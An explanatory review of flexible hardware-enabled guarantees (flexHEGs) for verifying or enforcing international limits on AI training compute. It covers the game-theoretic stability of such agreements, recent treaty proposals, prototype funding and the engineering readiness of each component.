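Suppose two rival blocs agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block a larger run. Under a verification-based agreement, the owner can go ahead but loses its proof of compliance, and the other bloc has to respond. It could impose sanctions, but Aarne and Petrie expect it would probably stop complying too, which would leave both blocs in more danger.

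| | Chips enforce rules | Chips only prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Tamper-responsive, as an owner may openly try to free its chips | Tamper-evident, with inspections |
| Updates | Forced, or owners could keep old rules | Voluntary, as others can reject proof based on old rules |
| Information that leaves the data centre | Possibly none | At least a short signed claim |
| Tracking of chips | Less necessary once the enclosures are reliable | Necessary, to know whose proof is missing |
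| Sovereignty | Other states help decide what a state's chips can do | A state can refuse and face the consequences |
| Leaving | Slow, by making new chips | Immediate |

Enforcement can be more private than verification. A chip that checks a rule itself doesn't need to report anything, and Aarne and Petrie think a mature ruleset might make it unnecessary to track or inspect most AI chips. If chips only prove compliance, a government can order owners to prove more. Because many safety requirements are too vague for a chip to check, Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the two approaches. Rules would ban the most dangerous training outright, and developers would share verified test results for other powerful models.

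### Missing chips and sudden exits

Verification works only on owners who fear punishment. A terrorist group with smuggled chips would send no proof, and a state could secretly use chips that it had reported lost. If the chips themselves enforced the rules, they would still block forbidden work in both cases.

Enforcing rules in only a few data centres adds little to proof of compliance, because an owner willing to break the rules openly could move the work to ordinary chips. Enforcement is most useful when nearly all the relevant chips have it.

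A state can leave a verification-based agreement overnight. Neither its chips nor its rivals' would block the training they had agreed to avoid, so everyone could start it immediately. Aarne and Petrie warn that the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous.

Leaving a ruleset-based agreement means making new chips without guarantee processors. Replacing a whole fleet would probably take years, given the useful life Petrie and Aarne cite for old accelerators. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and the parties could keep it that way. A slow exit would also reassure states that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI. They might otherwise feel pressure to use their military advantage while they still had it.

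### A model of the temptation to cheat

Critics of AI agreements say that each side would gain too much by cheating first. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple game in which two states or blocs can each keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side detects cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe harms both.

Keeping the agreement has a value of 1. W is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. The value of defecting first is therefore

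W × (1 − D) × p,

and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that W is at most 1.5. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put W between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. They suggest that D is at least 10%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher without coordination and also count lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

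They conclude that an agreement could be stable if defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. But their own figures give 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.01, so defecting is worth slightly more than staying. The appendix has the correct break-even chance of 74%, which the main text rounds up. (The main text also says that winning is worth "≥1.5 times" as much, where the argument needs "at most".)

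The agreement is therefore not stable at the headline figures. It becomes stable if W falls below 1.48, D rises above 11.1% or p falls below 74.1%, with the other two held fixed. The table shows the highest chance of winning at which the agreement would still hold.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Any | Any |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% | Any |
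| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% | 56% |

Where the figure is below 50%, a state would gain by defecting even without a head start. The value of winning matters most and is hardest to estimate because it depends on what a government wants. At W = 2 and a 10% risk, an agreement holds only if cheating first gives almost no advantage.

The appendix also gives 1/W as the level that D, the risk of catastrophe, must exceed for cooperation to be stable whatever the value of p. But the threshold that follows from its own inequality is 1 − 1/W. This correction lowers the required risk from 67% to 33% when W = 1.5 and raises it from 33% to 67% when W = 3.

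Two of the model's assumptions make agreements look more stable than they probably are. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction by AI, though Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of zero, the break-even chance would fall from 74% to 70%. The model also assumes that a working agreement removes all the major risks. If a 5% chance of catastrophe remained, the break-even chance would again be about 70%.

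A state that is already ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning and the other figures are unchanged, racing is worth 1.08 to it. Its rival would have to offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader by at least 8%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines this imbalance in another two-state model that includes the gap in capability as a variable. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The paper still argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

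*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, and a state cannot reduce the risk by waiting, it should race however large the risk is. The same holds in Aarne and Petrie's model once a rival has started racing, because the factor (1 − D) applies equally to joining the race and staying out. Fear of catastrophe supports an agreement only while each side believes that the other is holding back. This is a reason to want good verification, although the 2025 paper finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable.

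### When only one side escapes the rules

In this model, an agreement is better if it gives the first defector a smaller advantage. This is Aarne and Petrie's main reason for preferring verification.

Suppose blocs A, B and C must all sign any change to the rules, and A's engineers secretly find a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware. Physical tampering would free chips one at a time, but this flaw could free 100,000 in a day. When B and C find out, they ask to lift the cap on training runs for everyone, and A refuses to sign. B and C must then defeat a security system they helped design, or make new chips. If that took six months, A could do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, enough for 12 training runs at the capped size. A could also let the rules expire, which might stop its rivals' chips altogether.

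Under a verification-based agreement, A might cheat by forging proof, but B and C could respond the day they discovered it because their own chips would have no locks. With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, defecting would be worth 1.22 under the ruleset if A had a 90% chance of winning, and 0.81 under verification if A had a 60% chance. These chances are only illustrative, but they show how a ruleset could make cheating worthwhile.

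However, this comparison applies only once A has found a flaw. Without one, A can't break the ruleset, whereas any state can abandon a verification-based agreement at any time. Which system is more stable therefore depends on how likely a state is to find a flaw that works on many chips and keep it secret. For a new device with complex firmware, that seems likely enough to support Aarne and Petrie's preference. They add that even the possibility of this happening might make a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

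A voting rule that let any two of the three blocs lift restrictions would reduce the danger, because A could not then keep B and C locked in. But any two blocs could also end the agreement for everyone, even if nobody had cheated.

### When a short violation is enough

Enforcement has the advantage over proof of compliance if a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or give one state a decisive lead, because punishment would come too late. If chips sent proof almost continuously, the violator would have to succeed within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. The violator could have weeks if chips reported only once a month.

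Military systems raise a similar problem. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work. A state could prove today that its drones need human approval, then change them when a war starts. A chip that enforced the requirement would give a stronger guarantee, as long as nobody could replace it with an ordinary chip. Aarne and Petrie consider this use speculative.

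### Binding commitments

Binding commitments are a middle course. Petrie and colleagues propose renewing them early, before they expire. Suppose two blocs, A and B, each lock their chips to the 10^26 cap for a year from 1 January and promise to renew by 1 October. If A misses the deadline, B has three months' warning before A's lock expires.

The order of renewal matters because if B had already renewed all its chips for another year, it would have to obey the cap for that whole year while A was free to exceed it. The blocs could avoid this by renewing small batches in turn, as they might when first making the commitment.

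The commitments also limit how long one side can be bound by a cap that the other is evading. If A finds a way round the cap on 1 February, B stays bound for at most 11 months, and A cannot use a veto to extend that period. One-month commitments would reduce the wait to weeks, but would leave only days or weeks of warning before an exit.

This arrangement still needs a tamper-responsive enclosure because it involves a promise about the future. It does not constrain states that decline to commit, and smaller states would lose the vote that a common ruleset might give them. It looks like a good compromise for two wary rivals, especially if they start with short commitments on some of their chips.

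### Recent treaty proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for enforcement as well as verification. Its methods for checking chips include mechanisms that would let an executive council remotely disable the chips if it could not verify compliance. If no verification method was good enough, owners would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that it stayed off.

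Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven include on-site inspectors but only four include kill switches. Their own fallback is to cut the power to an entire facility. This needs no enforcement hardware in the chips, but it relies on the host state's cooperation, and a state leaving the agreement could lock the inspectors out. They also find that hidden data centres become too hard to detect as the computation needed for a violation falls. This is a problem for both systems, since neither can control ordinary chips that nobody has found.

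Ansari's view is closer to Aarne and Petrie's: governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA does, rather than to prevent it absolutely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says verification is likely feasible for many agreements, even if states need it very soon. It would, however, require substantial political will and some participation from the countries being checked.

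Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn the two countries' goals into specific claims that each could check. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research and testing.

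Verification can also start on a small scale. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if flexHEGs were scarce, developers could use a few to run agreed tests on finished models, and these informal checks might later grow into a treaty. They think states might at first accept checks on only publicly available models, because a company has less reason to spend huge sums on a model it can't release. Baker and colleagues warn that checking only public products would miss violations that developers keep private. A government with a secret military project, for example, would not need to release its model.

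## How far has the engineering got?

Since 2024, engineers have built or simulated several parts of a flexHEG, mostly separately. When Petrie and colleagues published their interim report in August 2024, work was already under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components, with open-source hardware and software. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor.

That leaves less than $2,500 for everything else, which is close to the $2,000 that a 5% surcharge on a $40,000 accelerator would provide. But this comparison understates the cost of a fully secure system, because the prototype was built to give other researchers something to improve and to make discussions with interested groups more concrete, not to meet all of the security requirements. Testing with an AI processor in that price range also reveals little about how the design would handle the heat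 and network speeds in a frontier data centre.

A prototype that measured power use at high resolution also existed by April 2025. Petrie and Aarne cite it as an example of a guarantee processor that engineers can add to existing hardware, but they don't give its accuracy or describe any attempt by outsiders to fool it. Measuring power also doesn't let a device block the accelerator. In 2026, experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson produced figures for this method on Nvidia's H200, so it is now among the better-tested parts of the proposal.

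### Grants for prototypes

In autumn 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, invited proposals for flexHEG research. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the fund asked for prototypes within 12 months and wanted components to advance from technology readiness levels 2–4 to level 6 or 7. On this nine-point scale, level 2 is an idea with a plausible use, level 4 is a component that works in the laboratory, and levels 6 and 7 are prototypes that work in realistic conditions.

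Grantees had to publish their designs and software by default. The fund allowed exceptions for tamper-evident parts because publishing how they work might help attackers. However, a treaty would need enclosures with open designs.

The fund's results page, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), gives a total of $4.1 million. Tallinn was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

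| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil (security layers and standards infrastructure) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

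These were recommendations, and the fund warned that some grants might not go ahead. Most are for "general support", so the list doesn't show how much money went to each component. Longterm Wiki records a separate $500,000 grant from the fund in 2024, for a company called Saturn Data to work on flexHEG prototypes.

A second funder, Longview Philanthropy, has since entered the field. Its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million for a wider class of chip-based controls. The money can pay for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and red-teaming, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses.

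### Enclosures and tamper responses

TamperSec is developing physical enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says that the product prevents attackers from modifying AI chips even at the nanometre scale. This is the company's own description, and the company was hiring someone to design and prototype hardware at the time. Jonathan Happel of TamperSec publicly demonstrated a tamper mesh in June 2025. A demonstration can show that a sensor detects an intrusion, but finding out how easily it can be bypassed requires tests by determined attackers.

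Another project supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund tested the most drastic tamper response, blowing up the chip. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the summary of a talk at a security conference that August, describes eight tests of small explosive charges on Nvidia's P100, a data centre GPU from 2016. Four tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect.

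These results don't support the summary's claim that the method is reliable and suitable for immediate deployment. The arrangement changed from test to test, so the experiments show that the method can work but not how often a finished product would. The researchers also left two large tasks for later: connecting the charge to a tamper sensor, and certifying a container that is safe to handle and transport. In a large data centre, even very rare false alarms would cause regular explosions. Antifuses, which disable a chip without an explosion, look much more suitable for a building where people work.

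### The guarantee processor and interlock

Designers of a guarantee processor can start from existing open-source security cores, such as OpenTitan. Petrie and Aarne also point to work by the company zeroRISC on secure boot with quantum-resistant signatures. In April 2025, the guarantee processor itself was still only planned. They wanted a design that could store months of logs, resist voltage glitches and recheck a small share of the accelerator's work. The team would then have it manufactured and, if possible, let attackers and auditors examine it.

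Recent work on intercepting data has concentrated on the edge of the data centre. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a monitoring device that needs no processor trusted by both sides. At that point it existed only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much.

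Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues cite an earlier system that used programmable network switches to remove hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Companies also sell FPGA-based network cards that run at 10 to 400 gigabits per second, and financial firms already use such equipment for records that regulators may examine.

A small demonstration would need the monitoring device, one server to run a model, and another to check the records. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. They also want security specialists to attack the design.

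Running the system would be affordable too. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens per second, the owner would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes of output a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

This device would monitor data entering and leaving the building. A flexHEG interlock also has to handle the much faster traffic between accelerators, which is a harder problem, and a successful demonstration of this device would not show that it can be solved.

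It might also make that problem less urgent. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system in which network taps collect evidence and separate machines, cut off from all networks, check random samples of it. The security-critical parts do only simple jobs such as hashing and comparing, while ordinary fast hardware repeats the computations. The two sides don't need a chip that they both trust. A system like this would not stop forbidden work from running, but if states need only proof of compliance, it could arrive sooner than a flexHEG and compete with it for money and engineers.

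### Workload checks and updates

Researchers have published more experiments on workload checks than on most other parts. They tested the 2026 classifiers described earlier on real GPUs, using workloads disguised by the same people who built the classifiers. Disguises devised by an outside team with a budget and a few months would be a harder test.

Petrie and Aarne had hoped for a guarantee processor that would log every operation as a program ran and automatically check the resulting compute graph, which they thought would be the most significant breakthrough. If this proved too difficult, they suggested classifying workloads from their general patterns instead. The experimental evidence now favours the fallback, at least for telling training apart from other work. A compute graph would still be much more useful for checking more detailed claims, such as whether a developer ran a safety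 test properly.

The signature check for multi-party updates is a few lines of pseudocode, and The Update Framework already uses similar methods for ordinary software. But none of the four projects in the 2025 roadmap includes multi-party approval as a deliverable. Testing the difficult parts, such as replacing lost keys and dealing with an owner who resists an update, would require a trial on real devices with keys held by organisations that don't trust one another.

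### The 2025 roadmap

Petrie and Aarne's roadmap describes a major effort by a third party with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Teams could largely pursue its four projects in parallel.

| Project | Main tasks | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing seals, cameras and other methods to data centres | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor | Analyse existing network controllers (2 to 4); design an open-source processor block (10 to 40) | 12 to 44 |
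| Accurate compute graph | Create a language for describing workloads and a way to check them (20); translate accelerator programs into it (4) | 24 |
| Automated checks | Basic checks (4); more sophisticated ones (10 or more) | 14 or more |
| Total | | 52 to 92 or more |

The total excludes the work of combining the four results into one system. At $250,000 per person-year, the labour would cost between $13 million and $23 million. A larger budget could also pay for test chips, equipment, integration and red teams. At the same rate, the $4.6 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would pay for about 18 person-years, roughly a third of the minimum.

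The first project is meant to produce only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, so even if it fully succeeds, the device will be better suited to proving compliance than to enforcing rules. Petrie and Aarne give stronger protection a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to prevent theft of their models. They suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge whether an enclosure could withstand an openly hostile state. Stopping such a state from using its own chips would therefore require a separate project, which these estimates don't include.

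### AI tools and verified firmware

AI coding and proof tools could change the estimates, which date from April 2025. The last two projects are mostly software and mathematics, and they account for at least 38 person-years. As an illustration, if AI tools halved those 38 person-years, the total would fall from 52–92 person-years to 33–73.

Formal verification was practical for some systems before recent AI tools existed. Dalrymple cites the HACMS project, which ran from 2013 to 2017. Petrie and Aarne write that the security code on some of the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified. These precedents suggest that a small guarantee processor's firmware could be proved correct, but they don't show how much AI reduces the work.

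Cheaper proofs would also leave much of the engineering work unchanged. A proof about software assumes that the chip executes each instruction correctly, but a voltage glitch can make it skip one. Manufacturers would still need time to produce test chips, and red teams would still need devices to attack. As software gets cheaper, the physical work is likely to take up a growing share of the budget and schedule.

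### How long deployment would take

If the parts fit easily into current data centres, Petrie and Aarne think deployment could happen within two to four years, through a firmware update or components added to existing accelerators. If they don't, accelerator manufacturers would have to build the flexHEG into new designs. The estimate for this route is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work in earnest. Changing the designs would take one to four years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier.

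How long older chips stay useful depends on how fast the world adds computing power. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, it grows about ninefold in 2.7 years and 26-fold in 3.9 years. If every chip sold after the launch had a flexHEG, older chips would by then make up about 11% and 4% of the total, respectively. If doubling took 20 months instead, reaching the same shares would take 5.4 to 7.8 years, and the whole process 6.4 to 11.8 years. A slowdown in construction might therefore give governments more time, but it would also keep unrestricted chips relevant for longer.

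The table applies Petrie and Aarne's estimates to two starting dates.

| Route | Started in April 2025 | Started in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or added components, with easy integration | April 2027 to April 2029 | December 2028 to December 2030 |
| Built into new accelerators, until old ones no longer matter at the frontier | End of 2028 to early 2033 | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. They feared that developers might still be using those buildings and chips when AI became far more powerful. The target was ambitious even in April 2025, because it depended on a well-funded effort starting immediately and on smooth integration. As of December 2026, the prototypes are of separate parts and grants are well below the proposed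 budget, so the target looks out of reach for a complete flexHEG.

Petrie and Aarne recommend investigating two questions about integration that could be studied cheaply now. The first is how often people need to open the machines for maintenance. The second is the exact timing of an accelerator's instructions and memory changes, which determines whether a guarantee processor can check declared operations without slowing them down. The answers would show which row of the table is more realistic.

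### Parts that companies are developing anyway

A flexHEG could borrow from products that companies sell for other reasons, most importantly confidential computing. In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version worked on a single machine with AMD or Intel processors. It did not yet support Nvidia's own Grace processors or several machines working together.

The range of supported hardware appears to have grown since then. Supermicro's vendor page, *Secure AI*, advertises confidential computing for a system with eight GPUs and for the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. This would help anyone who wants to encrypt and attest to work that runs on more than one GPU. But a rack is much smaller than a training cluster with thousands of accelerators, and the page does not show that the system would withstand attacks by an owner with physical access.

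Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, have been working on ways to record how a developer trained a model, using confidential computing. In EQTY's approach, secret keys inside the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that they match the signatures. Petrie and Aarne think methods like this could be deployed fairly quickly and might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major attack on its own hardware. Between states, these methods could provide some verification while better hardware is in development.

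Binding a model's weights to approved hardware is at an earlier stage. A September 2026 demonstration of one such scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, used synthetic evidence, so it did not show that the scheme works with attestations from real chips. Chips with better physical protection, such as AMD's Versal TR, are also coming.

These products leave a flexHEG project with less to invent. However, their makers design them for customers who want to protect their own data, so they are usually least secure against their owners. None of the companies has an obvious commercial reason to let a group of rival states control its firmware updates.

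### Public money and legal demand

That last gap is a reason for public funding. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend an open research programme with government support. It could be modelled on DARPA or run as a focused research organisation, a temporary institution set up to solve one technical problem. They argue that the technology would help AI spread more widely by easing customers' and governments' security worries. This argument may appeal more to politicians than a treaty that nobody has negotiated, but a programme built around customers' needs might neglect multi-party control.

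Laws could also create demand. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues relied partly on the AI Diffusion Framework for this demand. The framework, a set of US export controls announced in January 2025, would have required extensive security measures from 2026 in certain foreign data centres that ran controlled frontier models. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, removing one of the expected reasons to buy such hardware. The Chip Security Act would create some demand for location checks if Congress passed it, but these checks require much less than a flexHEG.

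Military buyers may want stronger hardware security too. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* describes a US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 meant to ensure that no company or foreign adversary can disable, degrade or modify a military system without authorisation. The blueprint also cites security requirements in section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act. Eclypsium sells hardware security, so it has an interest in emphasising such rules.

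The memorandum gives the military a reason to pay for tamper protection and firmware it can check, and a reason to avoid any chip that a group of foreign states could block with an update or by withholding a signature. Such legal demand would help pay for the enclosure and attestation features, but it could make enforced rules harder to adopt.

### Readiness of each component

The table compares the evidence for each part with the next test it would need for use in an agreement between rival states.

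| Component | Evidence so far | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | A public demonstration of a tamper mesh; certified enclosures for small, low-power computers | Keep a current accelerator cool at full power for months, then withstand skilled teams that have the design and hundreds of units |
| Tamper response | Eight destruction tests on an old GPU, with mixed results | Disable a working accelerator when a real sensor detects an attack, with very few false alarms |
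| Guarantee processor | Open-source security cores and a proof of concept with limited security | Manufacture an open design and have auditors from rival states confirm that random samples match it |
| Interlock | A simulation of a network-edge device at 39 megabits per second | Carry at least 800 gigabits per second of real training traffic without slowing the cluster |
| Workload classifiers | High accuracy on real GPUs, with weaknesses against some disguises | Catch disguises from outside teams across thousands of GPUs, with a manageable number of false alarms |
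| Compute graph checks | A plan and rough estimates of data volume | Log and check a large training run while its developer tries to falsify the record |
| Multi-party updates | Pseudocode and similar systems for ordinary software | Update a fleet using keys held by independent parties, despite a lost key, a faulty file and an owner who resists |
| Complete flexHEG | A roadmap from April 2025 | Run frontier workloads with all the parts working together, then survive attacks on the whole system |
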